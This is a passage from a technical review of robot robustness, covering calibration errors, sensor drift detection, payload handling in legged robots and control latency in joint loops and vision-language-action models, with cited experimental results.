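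Some systems do use calibration values directly. *Shadow* (2025) uses them to draw masks of a robot over the camera image, so that a policy trained on one arm can control another. *AxisGuide* (2026) draws the arm's directions of movement onto the image. The model in *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) plans movements from the camera's point of view, and the system then rotates them into the arm's coordinates. Each team added calibration errors on purpose:

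| System | Accurate calibration | Smaller error | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, mug task | 98% | 64% (1 cm, 5°) | 20% (2 cm, 10°) |
| Shadow, hexagon task | 76% | 16% (1 cm, 5°) | 0% (2 cm, 10°) |
| AxisGuide | 64.8% | 61.4% (3 cm, 3°) | 63.3% (3 cm, 6°) |
| From Fixed to Free Cameras | 64.0% | 63.3% (1°) | 58.7% (5°) |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but AxisGuide lost much less than Shadow. This may be because slightly misplaced arrows leave the picture intact, while a misplaced mask can hide part of the scene. One policy's calibration tolerance is therefore a poor guide to another's.

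### When training with bias isn't enough

Fixed errors of a few millimetres matter most in assembly. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (Chang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated benchmark in which an arm inserts a peg with 0.114 mm of clearance, meshes gears and threads a nut. The arm receives an estimate of the target part's position, and its error stays fixed throughout each attempt. With an accurate estimate, the benchmark's official policy succeeded in 97% to 99% of attempts. With a typical error of 5 mm along each axis, it succeeded in 32% with the peg, 50% with the gears and 60% with the nut.

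Training with equally large fixed errors raised the success rate to 78% with the gears and 73% with the nut, but left it at 30% with the peg. The policy had no camera, and the same wrong estimate entered both its readings and the coordinates of its commands, so no sensor could reveal the error until the peg touched something. The dancing humanoid, by contrast, could still use its other readings.

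Adding cameras didn't solve the problem by itself. Chang and colleagues trained a network with two cameras and a force sensor to copy demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a policy that couldn't detect the error, the network succeeded with the peg in only 31.5% of attempts. So they took demonstrations made with accurate estimates and shifted the recorded positions and commands by a random offset, leaving the images unchanged. The network then had to learn from the images how far to correct, and it succeeded in 95.8% of attempts. This method needs no new demonstrations.

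The team's main version, which learned from a simulated policy that was told the error, also worked on a real Franka arm, succeeding in 83.3% of 90 attempts with 5 mm errors, compared with 34.4% for the best policy without cameras. But increasing the camera's calibration error from 5 mm and 1° to 10 mm and 2° roughly halved its success rate with the gears.

Evidence on force-sensor bias is thin. On the Franka, drift in the sensor's vertical zero point and an unrelated software error lowered the performance of Chang and colleagues' policy by at most 5 percentage points. The cameras probably limited the damage, since removing the force sensor and retraining lowered performance by only 0 to 1 points with the gears and 5 to 8 with the nut, though by 12 to 18 with the peg. A policy that presses until the force reaches a set value would presumably be affected more, because a bias of 2 newtons changes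 the real force by 2 newtons.

### Detecting drift

Finding a sensor's bias takes a second source of information that doesn't share it. Bhatt and colleagues trained a network alongside their legged robot's policy to predict the IMU's readings from the joints. An engineer could compare these predictions with a real IMU's readings and treat a lasting difference as a sign of drift. The team didn't test this use, however, and an encoder offset could produce the same difference. Lu and colleagues found that adding 1° to both hip readings made the robot's height estimate drift by about a metre over a recorded walk. If a robot's height estimate rises steadily while it walks on a level floor, it may therefore have an encoder offset.

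For arms, Li and colleagues use the arm itself as the reference. Its joint angles give the position of every link relative to the base, and a depth camera shows where the links appear. If the two don't match, either the camera or the base has moved. To tell which, the system also compares the table and background with a picture of the empty workspace. If the background has shifted in the image, the camera has moved. The system then corrects the image and the commands. Together with some extra training on imperfect corrections, this raised average success with moved equipment from 43% to 80%.

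A wrong correction could be worse than none, so the system rejects any result that implies the base rose or sank by more than 2 cm or tilted by more than 2°, which a base standing on the floor can't do. In 240 simulated tests, this check caught only 23 of 41 badly wrong estimates and rejected 9 good ones. Most of the bad estimates it missed were off by 11 to 16 cm along a bare table, which has few features to compare. Fixing an object with a distinctive shape to the table might help.

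Known poses provide another check, but only if the robot is actually in the assumed pose. The IMU on Shehata's robot showed a constant forward tilt of about 2° when standing. An independent inclinometer confirmed the lean, so correcting the IMU would have introduced an error. Differences between the left and right ankle readings changed sign when the robot stood somewhere else, which suggested that they came from its stance and not its encoders. Repeating a check in several places is an easy way to distinguish stance effects from encoder errors. Shehata also advises against editing joint zeros by hand, which was the main suspected cause of another robot's drift while walking. Calibration with the manufacturer's help reduced a roll error from 0.47° to 0.08°.

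Scheduled recalibration can be quick. *A2I-Calib++* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) calibrates several IMUs on a Unitree Go2 using a 3.2-second movement, in which the robot dog rotates its body about all three axes with its feet planted, and about two seconds of calculation. In simulation, this located a sensor to within 0.3 cm. Calibration from ordinary walking was off by 21 cm because the feet slipped and the body rotated too little. On the real robot, the resulting position estimates were off by 0.37 metres with the special movement and 0.51 metres with walking. An existing calibration program reached 0.37 metres with either movement, so the special movement isn't always necessary.

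How often to recalibrate depends on the sensor. An IMU that drifts as it warms up needs a check after warm-up, and a camera needs one whenever someone may have bumped it. An operator can zero a force sensor before each job, with the gripper empty and in a known position. For joint encoders, a check can't reliably detect shifts smaller than the variation between repeated calibrations. When Lu and colleagues repeated their calibration in three sessions on an A3, the estimates varied by about 0.1° at the left ankle's pitch joint but by more than 1° at the right hip's yaw joint. A half-degree shift would therefore be noticeable at that ankle joint but hard to distinguish from calibration error at that hip joint.

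## Payload changes

A robot dog can gain a third of its weight as soon as someone puts a box on its back, whereas an encoder offset can take weeks to build up. How well the robot copes depends on how heavy the box is, where it sits and how the load changes over time. A constant, centred load makes every step harder by about the same amount, while an off-centre load also tips the robot to one side. The policy has only a step or two to respond to a sudden load, and a shifting load keeps changing the robot's balance.

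### A box seven centimetres off centre

A load of mass m, at a distance d from the centre of mass of a robot of mass M, changes four things:

- **Mass:** the feet must support M + m.
- **Centre of mass:** it moves towards the load by m·d/(M + m).
- **Inertia:** the trunk becomes harder to rotate. The load's contribution grows with d², so raising a box from 10 to 20 cm above the robot's centre of mass roughly quadruples it.
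- **Torque:** the leg joints must produce more of it, by an amount that depends on posture and on each foot's share of the weight.

The Unitree Go2 weighs 15.7 kg with its battery. If it carries 5 kg at a point 7 cm to the left of its centre line, its centre of mass moves 5 × 7/20.7, or 1.7 cm, to the left. If its left and right feet are 30 cm apart, the left feet carry 113 newtons and the right feet 90 when it stands still, compared with 77 on each side without the load. In the same posture, the motors in the left legs need about 47% more torque to hold the robot up, so their winding loss more than doubles.

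The standing robot is far from tipping over because its centre of mass is still 13 cm inside the left feet. Balancing is harder during a trot because the robot stands on only two diagonally opposite feet at a time. Its support is then a line instead of a rectangle, and the load adds a steady rolling moment of 3.4 newton-metres.

In *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control*, Wang, Lyu and Wang (2025) tested the same 7 cm offset on a real Go2. They ran each combination of policy and load ten times at 0.3 metres per second and checked whether the robot fell within 10 seconds. A policy trained without mass variation fell every time, even with 2.5 kg. One trained with −1 to +3 kg of added mass never fell with 2.5 kg but always fell with 5 kg. The team's own controller never fell with 2.5, 5 or 7.5 kg, although its policy was also trained without mass variation.

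That controller adds a third term to the PD law:

τ = kp(q\* − q) − kd·q̇ + τ_ff

The extra torque τ_ff comes from model predictive control (MPC), a program that repeatedly calculates which foot forces would keep a simplified model of the robot on course for the next 0.2 seconds. An ordinary policy can push harder only by moving its joint targets, which also changes how it steps. In this controller, the policy mainly moves the legs, and the MPC supplies most of the force. In simulation, the MPC's torque rose when the robot carried a 10 kg load.

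### Pelvis loads and wrist loads

A humanoid can hold a load much further from its body. A 10 kg box held 50 cm in front of the trunk produces a forward moment of about 49 newton-metres, while the same box strapped to the pelvis produces very little. The moment tilts the trunk, which moves the centre of mass, and the resulting error grows during the step:

ξ(T) = ξ(0)·e^(ω₀T), where ω₀ = √(g/z₀)

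Here ξ combines the position and velocity of the centre of mass, measured from the supporting foot, z₀ is the height of the centre of mass, and T is the duration of the step. *TACT-ful* (Ly, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses z₀ = 0.9 metres and T = 0.45 seconds for its humanoid. With these values, an uncorrected error of 1 cm grows to 4.4 cm by the end of the step.

To prepare the policy for loads, the team attached a virtual spring to the simulated robot, either close to the body or out in front of the shoulders, and rewarded the robot for yielding slightly to the pull. At its intended maximum stretch, the spring pulled with 80 newtons, about the weight of 8 kg. But the spring added no inertia, and the team varied the mass at the waist by only 2 kg either way, so the policy got little practice at starting and stopping a heavy mass.

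The team then tested the policy in simulation on uneven terrain, against a baseline that also used a depth camera:

| Load | TACT-ful | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 52% |
| 15 kg at the pelvis | 50% | 38% |
| 20 kg at the pelvis | 37% | 35% |
| 10 kg at the wrist | 65% | 50% |

Ly and colleagues attribute their policy's 15-point lead under the wrist load to their spring training. But the policy led by 18 points with no load, because it also chooses its footholds better. If the terrain was similar in both tests, better footholds could explain the whole lead. The results don't show whether a wrist load is harder than a pelvis load, because the team never tested the same mass in both places. On the real robot, they demonstrated the policy with a 20 kg backpack and a 7 kg tray but didn't measure success rates.

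### Inferring the load from recent motion

A robot without a load sensor can estimate its load from the way its legs respond to commands. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, turned this into a method that many later teams have built on. Training has two stages:

1. The simulator gives the policy "privileged" information that a real robot doesn't have: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the twelve motors, the ground friction and the terrain height. One network compresses these 17 numbers into eight, and the policy learns to walk using the eight.
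2. A second network learns to reproduce the eight numbers from the last half-second of sensor readings and commands. On the real robot, it replaces the privileged information and updates its estimate ten times a second.

One learned controller for the Unitree A1, a robot that weighs about 12 kg, was trained with loads of up to 6 kg. The real robot carried 12 kg over a 3-metre course with a high success rate in five trials. When the controller ran without its second network and the load exceeded 8 kg, the robot rarely fell but barely moved.

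In simulation, the full method succeeded in 73.5% of trials, close to the 76.2% of a policy that received the true information. A version that explicitly estimated the 17 physical quantities succeeded in 56.5%, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that explicit estimates were difficult and unnecessary. More recent results suggest that explicit estimates can be useful, at least for a few well-chosen quantities.

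In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) explicitly estimate the trunk's mass and the joints' limits. They trained a Go2 policy on trunk masses from 3 kg below normal to 7 kg above. When the load changes, the estimate settles within about 0.4 seconds, roughly one stride of a trotting robot. In ten trials per load, the real robot succeeded 70% of the time with 2.5 kg and 50% with 5 kg. With the mass input fixed at its normal value, the same policy succeeded 30% of the time with 2.5 kg and never with 5 kg.

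This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of estimating mass, because the fixed version had learned to rely on a mass figure and then received a wrong one. A policy trained without a mass figure might have coped better. The 50% success rate at 5 kg isn't very reassuring, because 5 kg was well inside the training range. However, the trials used a strict criterion that counted any joint speed above 15 radians per second as a failure, even if the robot stayed upright.

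The team also placed 5 kg on the robot while it was walking. The robot lowered its trunk, kept its feet on the ground for longer, and did not fall in the run they present. This response is sensible for balance but probably bad for heat, since Ségas and colleagues' robot stayed cool by walking on straighter legs.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, don't estimate the mass at all. They give the policy a residual, which is the torque that a simple model needs to explain the joint's motion minus the torque that the controller commanded:

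r = M(q)·q̈ + h(q, q̇) − τ_cmd

M is the mass matrix of the legs, and h covers gravity and the effects of joint speed. The model treats the trunk as fixed, so the residual r isn't zero even for an unloaded robot. A load changes the pattern of the residual across the twelve joints. The software estimates r without measuring acceleration. With the team's settings, the estimate reflects about two-thirds of a sudden change in r within half a second.

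The team trained the policy with −1 to +3 kg of added mass. They then had 100 simulated robots walk at 0.8 metres per second and, after three seconds, doubled each torso's mass from 5.6 to 11.2 kg. CARO's typical speed error rose only from about 0.08 to 0.09 metres per second, while an ordinary policy's rose from 0.075 to 0.125.

CARO's advantage over RMA appeared mainly at extreme loads. With 8.4 kg added to the torso from the start, CARO succeeded in 87.4% of simulated runs and the team's version of RMA in 84.6%. With 11.2 kg, CARO succeeded in 64.5% and RMA in 36.4%, while the ordinary policy never succeeded.

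The team increased the load on a real DeepRobotics Lite3 robot dog in steps of 0.5 kg. The ordinary policy fell at 6.5 kg, while CARO carried 8.5 kg. With 2.5 kg attached to one side, the ordinary policy leaned towards the load and veered off course, while CARO walked straight in three runs. But the residual, like Muraccioli and colleagues' observer, can't distinguish a heavy load from ground contact or weak motors.

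### Crossing a beam with the load on one side

An unknown load is much harder to handle when a robot must place its feet precisely. In *LOAD* (Ren, Zhu and Xiong, 2026), a Go2 crosses narrow beams with one-kilogram sandbags in a shopping basket on its back. If 6 kg of sandbags sit 8 cm to one side, they move the centre of mass by about 2 cm. That would hardly matter with the feet 30 cm apart, but a 10 cm beam with rounded edges has 4 cm of support on that side, and the shift uses up about half of it.

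The team trained with 0 to 8 kg and compared several ways of informing the policy about its load. One network estimates the trunk's mass, centre of mass and inertia explicitly. Another condenses the robot's recent motion into six numbers with no fixed physical meaning, much as RMA does. The table shows the success rates in simulation with 8 kg on the left side and an 8 cm beam:

| Information about the load | Success |
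|---|---|
| Neither network | 41.7% |
| Explicit estimate only | 62.0% |
| True mass, centre of mass and inertia only | 78.6% |
| Recent motion only | 91.7% |
| Explicit estimate and recent motion (LOAD) | 95.3% |

Giving the policy the robot's recent motion helped more than giving it even the true physical values, which partly supports Kumar and colleagues. Adding the explicit estimate helped further, especially when the policy used a depth camera instead of a perfect terrain map. When the robot carried 8 kg on a 10 cm beam, the camera version succeeded about 90% of the time with both recent motion and the estimate, and 70% with recent motion alone.

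The real robot crossed a 15 cm beam with 9 kg on one side and a 10 cm beam with 6 kg. When its controller relied on recent motion alone, it carried 6 kg across the 15 cm beam and could cross the 10 cm beam only without sandbags. These are the heaviest loads it carried across, so they don't show how reliably it could repeat the crossings.

### Loads that slide

All the loads so far were fastened down or treated as part of the trunk. A loose box can slide when the robot tilts or someone bumps it, and a 4 kg box that slides 10 cm moves a Go2's centre of mass by 2 cm. *Beyond Robustness* (2025) covers loads that move as the robot walks, such as a watermelon in a crate, and trains a policy to adapt to them using only the robot's joint and body sensors.

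Mehta, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Through the Load*, studied boxes that rest unfastened on a Go2's back while a person pushes them. In simulation, they pushed boxes of 2, 4 and 6 kg with 6 to 30 newtons for two seconds. With an existing policy that yields to pushes, the robot fell or lost the box in 53% of trials. Adding a reward for keeping the box on the robot's back reduced this to 22%, and the team's method, which also estimates the force on the box, reduced it to 20%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, while the force estimate mainly helped the robot move in the direction of the push.

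Failure rates were highest with light boxes and strong pushes. Friction explains this well. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a 10-newton push can slide a 2 kg box, but sliding a 6 kg box takes about 29 newtons.

The real robot walked 6 metres ten times with a loose 4 kg box. Its tilt averaged 1.7°, but the peak in each run averaged 7.4°, and 13.4° when a person pushed the box. At that tilt, a box slides under its own weight if the friction coefficient is below about 0.24, so a smooth plastic crate could slip off a smooth tray.

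### When a policy carries more than it trained with

Some policies keep working with payloads far heavier than those they were trained with. In *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, Jia, Roche and How (2026) trained a Go2 policy that generates a repeating wave for each joint and adjusts it using sensor feedback. Training included at most about 1.7 kg of added trunk mass. The real robot then carried 2.5, 3.8 and 5.9 kg, twice each, at commanded speeds of up to 2 metres per second, and didn't fall in any of the runs.

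One likely reason is a stiff joint controller. Jia and colleagues set the joint stiffness, kp, to 110 newton-metres per radian, while Li and colleagues used 20 on the same type of robot. If a load requires 3 extra newton-metres at a knee, the joint sags 1.6° at the stiffer setting and 8.6° at the softer one, unless the policy adjusts the target angle to compensate. The load therefore disturbs the stiffer robot's gait much less.

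Training with weakened motors may also prepare a policy for heavier loads than its mass range suggests. Yang and colleagues varied motor strength by 20% and added up to 3 kg during training. An 11.2 kg robot carrying 3 kg with motors at 80% strength has to work its legs about as hard as one carrying 6.5 kg with full-strength motors, and 6.5 kg is the load at which their ordinary policy fell. The equivalence is rough because weak motors don't reproduce a load's inertia, and the close match may be a coincidence.

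On flat ground with a centred load, extra mass mostly requires more force in the same directions, so a policy can plausibly carry more than it was trained on while the motors have torque to spare. The training limit matters more when there is less room for error. Wang and colleagues' policy, trained with a 3 kg limit, never managed 5 kg placed 7 cm off centre. On Ren and colleagues' narrowest beam, LOAD's success rate fell from 95.3% with 8 kg to 69.8% with 10 kg. Even a policy that received the true mass and inertia did worse with 10 to 12 kg. Better load estimates alone therefore can't solve the problem, because the policy must also be able to walk with such a load.

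A policy can be relied on beyond its training range only under conditions close to those in which it has been tested, and only if the tests included more than a few runs. Six runs without a fall are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a fall rate as high as 39%. The two runs with the 5.9 kg load, taken alone, are compatible with a rate as high as 78%.

### A controller with no training range

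Model-based controllers can adapt to a load without having trained on one. Amanzadeh, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Control with Indirect Adaptive Laws for Payload Transportation by Quadrupedal Robots*, work that first appeared in a journal in 2024, used MPC on the A1, the same model of robot as in RMA. Their controller predicts the robot's next state x̂ from estimated physical parameters θ̂, such as mass and inertia, and then corrects them:

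new θ̂ = θ̂ + λ·Γᵀ·(x − x̂)

Here x is the measured state, Γ describes how the prediction depends on each parameter, and λ sets the size of the correction. For example, if the trunk sinks more than predicted, the estimated mass rises.

The robot carried 13.6 kg on flat ground at 0.5 metres per second and 11.3 kg over wooden blocks at 0.4 metres per second. In another test, the team increased the robot's load from 6.5 to 9.1 kg as it walked over blocks. In simulation with a 6.5 kg load, the adaptive controller crossed 88% of 1,500 random 30-metre courses, compared with 19% for the same controller without adaptation.

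The two approaches can carry about equally heavy loads. RMA also carried roughly the A1's own weight, and Amanzadeh and colleagues cite another learned controller that carried 115% of that weight on flat ground. The adaptive controller has the advantage of producing a mass estimate that engineers can read. The team also proved that, under certain conditions, the controller's prediction error shrinks to zero. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the parameters become correct or that the robot stays upright, and the method assumes that the load is fixed rigidly to the trunk. A learned policy with forces supplied by MPC, like that of Wang and colleagues, is a reasonable compromise.

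### What a payload rating should include

Robot makers usually state a maximum payload. For the Go2 it is about 10 to 12 kg, depending on the version, but Li and colleagues' policy failed half its trials with 5 kg, so the maker's limit doesn't carry over to a new policy on the same robot. If an operator relies on that limit and the robot falls while carrying 5 kg, the policy has a functional insufficiency, because no part has failed and the load is within the declared use.

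The hardware tests differ in much more than mass:

| Test | Added mass in training | Load carried | Position | Speed | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, A1 | 0 to 6 kg | 12 kg | On the trunk | Trained for up to 0.35 m/s | 3 m |
| Wang and colleagues, Go2, ordinary policy | −1 to +3 kg | 2.5 kg | 7 cm to one side | 0.3 m/s | 10 s |
| Yang and colleagues, Lite3 | −1 to +3 kg | 8.5 kg | On the trunk | Not reported | Not reported |
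| Ren and colleagues, Go2 | 0 to 8 kg | 9 kg | One side, on a 15 cm beam | 0.6 m/s commanded | 3 m |
| Jia and colleagues, Go2 | Up to 1.7 kg | 5.9 kg | On the trunk | Up to 2 m/s commanded | Not reported |
| Amanzadeh and colleagues, A1 | None needed | 13.6 kg | On the trunk | 0.5 m/s | Not reported |

A payload rating for a learned policy therefore needs to specify mass, position, speed and duration. For example, a maker might permit 5 kg, strapped down within 2 cm of the centre line, at up to 0.5 metres per second for 15 minutes on level ground. Position matters because moving a load a few centimetres can make it too hard for the policy to carry. Speed matters because a low battery limits the motors most during fast steps. Arms need a rating too, since the heavy-payload scenario in RoboStress more than halved π0.5's success rate. For an arm, the equivalent of position is reach.

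How long the robot carries the load is the easiest factor to overlook. A ten-second test can show that a robot keeps its balance, but it would miss the overheating that stopped a Go2 after 19 minutes with 5 kg on its back. A manufacturer that allows unsecured loads may also need to set a minimum mass, because a light box is easier to knock off.

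## Control latency

Control latency is the time between a sensor reading and the movement based on it. A robot that has just picked up a box needs new commands within a step or two, and high latency can make them arrive too late. In the loop that controls the joints, a delay of a few milliseconds matters. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes hundreds of milliseconds to plan, and the harm this does depends on how the robot and its surroundings change in the meantime.

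### Phase lag in the joint loop

If a joint swings back and forth f times a second, each full swing is 360°. A torque that arrives T seconds late therefore lags behind the motion by

phase lag = 360° · f · T

At 10 Hz, a 3 ms delay adds 11° of phase lag and a 20 ms delay adds 72°. At 2.5 Hz, about the stride rate of a trotting robot dog, a 20 ms delay adds only 18°. The longer delay therefore hardly affects the dog's strides, but it does impair quick corrections after a bad landing.

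A late torque can make a joint oscillate because the spring term in the PD law pushes at the wrong moment. Suppose the joint swings upwards through its target. Without a delay, the spring torque is zero at that point. With a delay, the controller is still responding to a position below the target, so it keeps pushing upwards and speeds the joint up. The same happens on the way down, so the spring adds energy on every pass. The damping term has to remove that energy, but it is late too. Together, the two terms give the joint an effective damping of

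kd·cos φ − kp·sin φ/(2πf)

where φ is the phase lag.

In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) set kp to 50 and kd to 1.5 on their robot dog. With these gains, the effective damping at 10 Hz falls from 1.5 with no delay to 1.32 with a 3 ms delay and −0.29 with a 20 ms delay. When damping is negative, the controller adds energy to the oscillation instead of removing it. A stability calculation using the team's measured inertia and damping gives a maximum delay of about 17 ms for the knee. With a longer delay, the knee would oscillate at about 11 Hz even with a fixed target.

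A delay slightly below the stability limit leaves the joint stable but poorly damped. Vibration from one footfall then lasts until the next, so a gait that was steady in the simulator shakes on the robot. Hwangbo and colleagues suspected unmodelled delays when ANYmal's legs shook violently.

Stiff joints tolerate less delay. For slow vibrations, a delay T reduces damping by roughly kp·T, where kp is the joint's stiffness. The same delay therefore removes more than five times as much damping at a stiffness of 110, which helped Jia and colleagues' robot carry heavy loads, as at a stiffness of 20.

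To measure the delay, Hong and colleagues drove an actuator with a torque that combined many sine waves between 0.1 and 100 Hz, and recorded its speed. Damping mainly affects how strongly the actuator responds at low frequencies, and inertia mainly affects how quickly the response weakens at high frequencies. A delay leaves the strength of the response unchanged but adds a phase lag proportional to frequency, so the team could distinguish it from damping and inertia. They measured a delay of 3 ms and simulated it by using 3 ms time steps and applying each torque one step late. Other teams fit the delay along with friction and inertia, as in PACE.

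All the simulators the team compared had the same fixed delay, so the results don't show how much modelling the delay helped. Training with a fixed delay also doesn't expose the policy to delays that vary.

### How old an action can be

For a VLA, the delay that matters is the age of the camera image behind each action. Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Observation Behind*, give a timing rule for a robot that keeps moving while its model computes the next action chunk:

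d ≤ e ≤ H − d

H is the number of actions in a chunk, d is the delay in control steps, and e is the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk. When a chunk arrives, the moments for its first d actions have already passed, so e can be at most H − d. The robot must also execute at least d actions from each chunk, because the computer works on one chunk at a time and needs at least d steps to deliver the next one. Both limits can hold only if the chunk is at least twice as long as the delay.

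*From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes NEO-VLA, a model that takes 262 ms to return a 30-step chunk of actions on an RTX 3090 graphics card. If the robot runs at 50 Hz, each step takes 20 ms and the delay is 13.1 steps. Sendai and colleagues would round this down, but Chen (2026) rounds up in *Same Path, Less Time*, which is safer because the chunk arrives too late for the 13th step. Rounding up gives a delay of d = 14 steps, so the robot can execute between 14 and 16 actions from each chunk.

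Once the software has converted the chunk into joint angles, the total delay is 286 ms, or 15 steps, and even that small choice is gone because the robot has to execute exactly 15 actions. If the delay exceeds 300 ms, no value of e works, and the robot runs out of actions before the next chunk arrives.

The model refines each chunk in ten passes. Cutting the passes to two shortens the total to 179 ms and widens the range to 9–21 actions. However, it also changes the actions, and the team measured success only with ten passes.

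A robot that satisfies the rule still acts on old images. With a delay of 14 steps and chunks of 16 actions, the last action in each chunk is based on an image about 0.6 seconds old. A cup moving at 10 cm per second moves 6 cm in that time.

### Four tests with different answers

Tests of control delays seem to contradict each other. In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) delayed a robot's commands by up to two seconds and saw no clear loss of success. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) added up to 200 ms without slowing their robot's work. But in *DynamicVLA*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that success dropped once the delay exceeded half an action chunk. In *VLALagBench*, a 100 ms delay nearly halved success on one task.

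| Test | Robot during inference | Target | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, real two-armed robot | Waits | Still | 0 to 2,000 ms added | 9 or 10 successes out of 10 at every delay |
| Black and colleagues, six real tasks | Keeps moving | Mostly still | 100 or 200 ms added | No loss of throughput |
| Xie and colleagues, simulation | Keeps moving | Moving | 80 to 320 ms added | 47.1% success up to 160 ms, then 44.4% and 41.9% |
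| *VLALagBench*, simulated bowl onto a plate | Waits | Moving at 0.1 m/s | 100 ms in total | Success falls from 71.5% to 40.5% |

Most of the disagreement comes from two differences: whether the robot waits for each chunk, and whether the world moves while the model computes.

### When the robot waits and the scene is still

If the robot stops while it waits and nothing else moves, an old image is still accurate, so the delay makes the task slower but no harder. Ten attempts per delay are too few to rule out a moderate effect, since 9 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate as low as 60%. But a second experiment also found little difference in success. Nguyen and colleagues ran one policy on four computers, and a UR10e arm used it to put a cup in a basket. The time from request to reply ranged from 111 ms to 3.65 seconds. The arm succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with the fastest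 computer and 14 of 20 with the slowest. It always picked up the cup, and all 27 failures among the 80 attempts happened when it let go. With the slowest computer, it spent 73% of its time waiting.

These success rates could mislead anyone planning to run such a robot near people. The arm executed 25 actions from each chunk at 20 Hz, which took 1.25 seconds. With the slowest computer, it stood still for 3.65 seconds and then moved according to an image that was up to 4.9 seconds old by the end. If someone reached for the cup during the pause, the policy wouldn't receive an image of the hand until the movement was over.

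A robot that acts for too long between images can fail even when nothing else moves. In simulation, the same type of policy succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when it executed 16 actions from each 50-step chunk, but in only 19 of 50 when it executed all 50. Small errors build up during a long movement, and the policy can correct them only when it gets a new image.

### When the robot keeps moving

To avoid pausing between chunks of actions, many systems compute the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. The robot moves during the delay, so even in a still scene the new chunk starts from a position the robot has left. The software has to skip the actions whose time has passed. When Chen instead started each late chunk at its first action, a simulated arm running at 1.5 times its normal speed repeated movements it had already made, and its success rate fell from 93.5% to 71%.

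Skipping actions doesn't guarantee a smooth change from one chunk to the next. If the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it under, switching halfway causes a jerk, and averaging the two could send the arm into the obstacle.

Real-time chunking, the method of Black and colleagues, makes the new chunk continue the old one. VLAs such as π0.5 start from random numbers and refine them into actions over several passes. During these passes, the method does the following:

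1. It estimates the delay d and fixes the first d actions of the new chunk to those the robot will execute anyway.
2. It pulls the next actions towards the old chunk, strongly at first and then less and less, so the policy can still respond to the new image.
3. It leaves the actions beyond the end of the old chunk free.

"Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies" reports tests of real-time chunking, a method that computes the next chunk of actions while the robot carries out the current one. A two-armed robot running π0.5 lit a candle with a match, plugged in a network cable, made a bed, folded laundry and put dishes in a sink. There were ten trials for each combination of task, method and delay, 480 in all. With real-time chunking, throughput, the share of the task completed per unit of time, didn't fall when 100 or 200 ms of delay was added. It fell steadily when the robot waited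 for each chunk to be computed. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate enough to trigger the robot's protective stop at both added delays.

This is good evidence for real-time chunking in ordinary manual work, but the conditions were favourable. The longest delay was about 16 steps of a 50-step chunk, well within the timing rule, and objects such as a pillow or a network cable mostly stay still. But in twelve simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, the method's success rate fell as the delay grew, though less than that of the alternatives.

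Sendai and colleagues found the same decline on these tasks. To counter it, they added a small second network that runs at every control step and corrects the current action using the latest observation. On the throwing and catching tasks, this raised the success rate by up to 23 percentage points over real-time chunking. On a simulated household benchmark with a ten-step delay and 40 actions per chunk, the success rate was 84.2%, compared with 64.4% for simply switching chunks.

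### When the target moves too

Xie and colleagues built a policy to catch objects moving at up to 1 metre per second. It computes actions in chunks of 20, which the robot executes at 25 Hz. Computing a chunk takes 0.226 seconds, or about 6 steps, and the total delay can reach 10 steps before the robot has to wait for the next chunk. In simulation, success stayed at 47.06% with 2 or 4 extra steps of delay. With 6 or 8 extra steps, the robot sometimes had to wait, and success fell to 44.44% and 41.94% respectively.

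The success rate drops where the rule predicts, but the identical results before the drop are suspicious. The team reports a rate of 47.06%, which is 847 successes in 1,800 trials, for each condition with no added delay, 2 steps or 4 steps. Extra delay makes every action older, so one would expect the rate to change a little, if only by chance.

The other comparisons show larger effects. Success fell to 36.1% when the robot waited for each chunk of actions, and to 39.7% when it kept moving but didn't skip the outdated actions. Real-time chunking without the skipping reached 39.8%, so smoother transitions made almost no difference to how often the robot succeeded.

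*VLALagBench* tests three VLAs on moving targets, with delays from 0 to 250 ms and 200 episodes per condition. A simulated arm drops a package into a basket, sets a bowl on a plate, picks a bowl off a cabinet or opens a drawer while the target moves round a closed path at up to 0.2 metres per second. When the target was almost stationary, a 200 ms delay changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. At 0.1 metres per second, a 100 ms delay reduced its success rate at picking up the bowl from 86.5% to 74%, a much smaller loss than in the plate task.

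One reason for the losses is that the arm aims at a place the target has left. The bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, and in 200 ms the plate moves 2 cm. The basket's opening is 12 cm wide, so the same shift matters less. If d is the delay in steps and the robot executes e actions per chunk, the average age of the image behind an action is

- (e − 1)/2 + d if the robot waits for each chunk
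- (3d − 1)/2 if it keeps moving and starts computing a new chunk as soon as the last one is ready.

With e = 5 and no delay, a waiting robot acts on images that are 2 steps old on average, because it takes in a new image only once every five actions. A robot that replans continuously with a one-step delay acts on images that are 1 step old. This explains why, with the plate moving at 0.125 metres per second, success was higher with a 50 ms delay and continuous replanning (70%) than with no delay (51.5%).

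Pausing for inference can also make a learned controller fail when its target is moving. The controller π0.5 was trained on demonstrations with still objects, and it moves the robot's hand at nearly the same speed however fast the target goes. Waiting 200 ms for each chunk of actions cut the hand's average speed towards a moving basket by 34%, so the hand fell behind. When the robot kept moving during inference, its success rate with the basket moving at 0.1 metres per second rose from 48.5% to 81.5%, although the images were just as old.

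The researchers combine both effects in a formula that treats a delay as if it made the target faster:

λ = 1 + a·(s − s₀)/s₀ + b·I/e

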